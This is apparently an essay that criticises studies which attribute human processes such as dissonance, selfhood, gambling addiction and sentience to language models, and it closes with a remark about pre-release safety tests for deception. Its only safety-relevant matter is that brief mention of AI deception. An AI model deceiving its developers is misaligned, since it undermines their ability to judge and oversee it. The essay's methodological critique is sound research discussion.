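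Psychologists also disagree about what happens in people. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) builds three rival theories into simulated people as separate decision procedures. In Festinger's theory, conflict between thoughts causes discomfort. In Aronson's version, the conflict is with a person's view of herself. Bem's theory doesn't require discomfort, because people infer their opinions from what they see themselves do. Anyone claiming that GPT-4o shares "the" human process would have to specify which of these they mean.

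Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first study three times, changing only whether GPT-4o wrote the essay or received it in the user's message. The ratings shifted towards the essay in both cases. This is good evidence that the basic shift does not depend on the model having written the text, and it also counts against Bem's theory as an explanation.

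However, Cummins and colleagues varied who wrote the essay, not whether the prompt offered a choice, so their experiments do not test the main evidence for "selfhood". They argue instead that small, arbitrary changes to a prompt can alter a model's output dramatically, and the two versions of Lehr's prompt do differ in wording. It is reasonable to suspect that this difference affected the result, and trying several wordings of each version would test that.

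In their *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues reject the charge of anthropomorphism because they had written that GPT-4o mimics dissonance and is not sentient. They also present new data that they say invalidate the critics' evidence. Part of the disagreement is about the word "mimics". If it means that the model's ratings follow the human pattern, the data support a claim about its responses, except for the large shift under orders. Attributing a "drive" or an analogue of a self to the model is a claim about what happens inside it, and neither the original experiments nor the repetitions examine its activations.

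### Gambling addiction in a slot-machine game

Interpretability evidence can make an overclaim harder to notice. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had four models play a slot machine with a starting balance of $100. Each bet had a 30% chance of winning and paid three times the stake, so players lost an average of 10 cents per dollar bet. Before each round, the model could bet or quit. In half of the 12,800 games, every bet was $10. In the rest, the model chose an amount from $5 to $100.

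| Model | Bankrupt, fixed bets | Bankrupt, chosen bets | Average rounds, fixed bets | Average rounds, chosen bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | 5.2 | 27.5 |

Lee and colleagues take the higher bankruptcy rates as evidence that greater autonomy makes models take more risks. But a player who can bet $100 may lose it all in one round, while a player who bets $10 at a time needs at least ten rounds to lose that much, and the models usually quit well before then. A later version of the paper partly addresses this problem by giving GPT-4o-mini the same maximum bet in both conditions. Choosing the amount still raised bankruptcy by 11 to 18 percentage points, so the larger bets don't fully explain the difference.

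To measure irrational play, the researchers combined three quantities:

irrationality = 0.4 × average share of the balance bet + 0.3 × share of losses followed by a larger bet + 0.3 × share of bets that are at least half the balance

Across prompts, the correlation between the index and bankruptcy ranged from 0.77 to 0.93. The paper presents this as a sign that bankruptcy in models is part of a pattern like that of human gambling addicts. But a player normally goes bankrupt by betting everything she has left, which raises the index by definition. A player who bets her entire $100 in the first round and loses scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.7.

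The index can also count sensible play as irrational. Some prompts told the model that its goal was to double its $100 to $200. A $50 bet has a 30% chance of doing this immediately, because a win pays $150 and the model still has the other $50. If the bet loses, the model can keep playing with that $50. Betting $10 at a time until reaching $200 or nothing succeeds only about a quarter of the time. Large bets are therefore the better way to reach the goal, but the index counts a $50 bet as extreme.

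The evidence for loss chasing is weak as well. Loss chasing, a diagnostic criterion for gambling disorder, means continuing to gamble to win back losses. The models raised their bets after 14.5–22% of winning streaks but only 7–10% of losing ones, and they were more likely to quit after losing. Lee and colleagues emphasise the stronger response to wins, which they say matches research on human gamblers. But anyone who always bets a tenth of her balance will also bet more after a win. If she bets $10 of her $100 and wins $20, she has $120, and her next bet is $12.

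The data support a narrower claim about the models' responses, that they often accept losing bets and that some lose everything when they can choose how much to bet. Calling this addiction adds a diagnosis. In people, that diagnosis also requires distress or impairment in their lives, which short games on a simulated slot machine cannot show.

### An internal cause without a shared process

Lee and colleagues then examined Llama-3.1-8B's activations using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites them as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They recorded these features at the final decision in 211 games that ended in bankruptcy and 6,189 in which Llama quit. Of the features examined, 3,365 differed clearly between the two groups.

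The next step was a form of activation patching. The researchers set features to their average value in one group and watched how Llama's decisions changed. They identified 361 features that made it play more safely and 80 that made it take more risks. In risky situations, the safe features raised the rate of quitting by 28.4 percentage points and lowered bankruptcy by 14.2. The risky ones lowered quitting by 7.8 points and raised bankruptcy by 11.7. (The paper's summary credits the safe features with a 29.6% reduction in bankruptcy, but that figure is the increase in quitting in safe situations.)

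Changing the features changed what Llama did, which is evidence for an internal-cause claim. It is less clear what the features represent. They come from the last seven of Llama's 32 layers, so some may do little more than make the word for betting or quitting more likely. The prompts in the two groups of games also showed different balances and histories, and some features may represent those.

Lee and colleagues conclude from these results that AI systems have "human-like addiction mechanisms at the neural level". But the experiment doesn't compare Llama's features with any process in people. If a program bets whenever a stored number exceeds 5, changing the number can change the bets. The number is therefore an internal cause, but nobody would call it a mechanism of human addiction. Any system that decides whether to bet must contain some state that determines its choice. Finding that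 state in Llama would support the claim of a shared process only if researchers had a specific account of addiction in people and showed that the state plays the role described in it.

Suppose addiction develops in people because repeated gambling changes how they respond to the next game. Llama's weights stay fixed while it plays, so any comparable change would have to come from the history in its prompt. Researchers could keep the current balance the same, vary the history and trace its effect on the next bet. A match with people in this test would be better evidence about addiction than finding 441 features that push a model towards betting or quitting.

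Even the behaviour may be too unstable for a clinical label. In the first version of the paper, Llama went bankrupt in 3.3% of games. In the later version, it went bankrupt in 0.4% of games with fixed bets and 72.3% when it chose its bets, or about 36% overall. Differences between the printed prompts may account for the change. The earlier prompt included an instruction to be rational and strategic, while the later one began by placing the model in a casino. The later version is also more cautious in places, acknowledging that its scan for gambling-related language measures wording and that nobody has validated the scan's rules against human judgement.

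### Remedies that work on people

When an error in a model has the same name as one in people, researchers may try the same remedy for both. This can fail even when the response patterns match. For example, people tend to improve things by adding to them and overlook what they could take away. *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction* compares this addition bias in people, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Making subtraction the more efficient solution reduced the bias in people but strengthened it in GPT-4, so a remedy for GPT-4 based on the human result would have made the bias worse.

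According to the same study, similar results from the models and people might suggest that the technology behind the models "closely mimic[s] human cognition". That is more than a match can show. The opposite responses to efficiency show why researchers should vary the conditions before they draw such a conclusion.

Research on people can still supply ideas. *Mitigating Gambling-Like Risk-Taking Behaviors in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends the gambling analogy partly because it offers "proven intervention strategies" from the treatment of addiction. The paper adapts ideas from gambling research, including loss aversion and better judgement of probabilities, to train models, and reports a test in which this training reduced risk-taking without making the models less capable. Success in treating people was a reason to try the training, but only the test is evidence about its effect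 on models.

### Models in place of participants

Some researchers use models as cheap substitutes for human participants. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* describes an attempt to rerun studies from the replication project Many Labs 2 with GPT-3.5. Six studies could not be analysed because GPT-3.5 gave nearly the same answer every time, as though an opinion question had one correct answer. In another study, two answers that rise together in people moved in opposite directions in GPT-3.5.

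GPT-3.5 did match people in some studies. In an experiment on whether reading about an orderly world makes people more willing to pursue their goals, the original effect was 0.49 standard deviations. Many Labs 2 found −0.02 and GPT-3.5 gave 0.06, so the model's result was close to the better human data. But nobody could have known which studies would match without running them on people. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and one trained on human choices, such as Centaur, would presumably match more often. A researcher who uses a model to predict a new experiment still needs evidence that the match extends to that experiment.

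People can also make this mistake in reverse. Because a system that predicts words can talk like a person, someone may conclude that people think by predicting words. This also infers a shared process from matching output. It could lead people to take one another's reasons, or a patient's description of an illness, less seriously than they deserve.

### Behaviour as evidence of a mind

Overclaiming matters more when the claim concerns sentience, the capacity to feel. Researchers look for behavioural markers of sentience in animals. An animal that tends a wound, or gives up food to avoid an electric shock, is more likely to feel pain than one that does neither. This behaviour is evidence of pain in animals because they have not read descriptions of how others behave when in pain.

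The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch point out that systems trained on human text can reproduce the markers of sentience without having the sentience those markers indicate in animals. Training makes the behaviour likely whether or not the model feels anything, so the behaviour is weak evidence for sentience. This does not show that the model lacks sentience, since a system that did feel something could have learned the same sentences.

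Lehr and colleagues make no claim about consciousness, but their argument about selfhood still infers too much from behaviour. They treat sensitivity to choice as a sign of a self because it is one in people. PsyPost quotes Lehr as saying that the choice effect made his jaw drop, since he had expected only the preceding text to have an effect. His surprise is a fair reason to investigate, but an explanation based on learning from text may also predict the choice effect.

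Internal structure is harder to copy from text than a statement about pain. According to global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes. If researchers found a similar arrangement in a model, and changing it had the effects the theory predicts, this would be better evidence than anything the model wrote about itself. But it would support only a claim about how the model shares information. Concluding that the model has experiences would also require reason to believe that the theory is right about people, and that sharing information in this way is enough for experience in a system without a brain.

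### Would "anchoring-like" help?

As one remedy for overclaiming, the forum post *Not a Goal. A Goal-like behavior* recommends terms such as "goal-like" and "deception-like", which let people discuss what models do without implying that the models have goals or intentions. A commenter asked when the suffix can be dropped, since a bomb really explodes and a computer really calculates. The post's author replied that it should stay until somebody has shown that the system has the relevant capacity, and later described the boundary as deliberately fuzzy.

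Adding "-like" to the name of a bias is misleading when the bias has a functional definition. "Anchoring-like" suggests that something is missing, although a model that shows the response pattern meets the whole definition. With a word like "addiction", something probably is missing, but the suffix doesn't specify what. Nor does the suffix prevent overclaiming. Lee and colleagues write of "addiction-like" behaviour throughout and still conclude that models have human-like addiction mechanisms.

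Stating the level of each claim is more informative. For the two papers, it might look like this:

| Published wording | A statement of what the experiment found |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o has a functional analogue of selfhood | GPT-4o's ratings of Putin shifted towards the essay it had written, and by about a third more if the prompt offered a choice |
| Models have human-like addiction mechanisms | Changing certain features in Llama-3.1-8B changed how often it stopped betting |

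These sentences would make duller titles, but readers can tell from them what to test next. Researchers can still make a stronger claim if they have the evidence for it.

A paper can clearly limit its claims to behaviour and then overclaim by saying that the process behind it differs from people's. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, a study of how well models infer what people think, cautions that human-like responses do not mean that the underlying cognition is similar. But it also attributes the models' successes and failures to "non-human-like processes", which is a claim about process, as is the similar disclaimer in *CogBias*.

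### The risk of claiming too little

Cummins and colleagues are right that the text in the prompt contributes to every effect in a language model, but because this is true of every effect, it cannot help anyone choose between explanations. In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) object to a similar move, in which people dismiss models as "just" predicting the next token without specifying which capacity the models lack. Many different processes could produce the prediction.

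A more careful sceptic might adopt the rule that behaviour is evidence of a mental capacity only if there is a theoretical reason to expect that capacity in the system. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, uses probabilities to argue that this rule has an absurd consequence. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the problem.

Suppose half of all AI systems have some feature that understanding requires, such as a connection between words and things in the world. Without the feature, no system understands language. Of the systems with it, 40% do, and among those that also pass a certain test, 80% do. A system about which one knows nothing therefore has a 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% chance of understanding language. If passing the test is to be no evidence for a system whose features are unknown, the chance must still be 20% after it passes:

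0.8 × P(feature | passed) = 0.2, so P(feature | passed) = 0.25

Understanding requires this feature, yet passing the test of understanding has cut the probability that a system has it from 50% to 25%. If half of all systems pass, failing raises that probability to 75%, so failing the test would count as evidence for the feature.

Rushing finds a similar problem with a weaker rule under which behaviour counts for very little. He recommends that researchers revise their theories of what produces a behaviour as test results come in. This matters for safety tests, where developers look for abilities such as deception before they release a model. They may hold back a harmless model if they treat every suspicious answer as proof of an intention to deceive, or release a dangerous one if they treat no answer as evidence.
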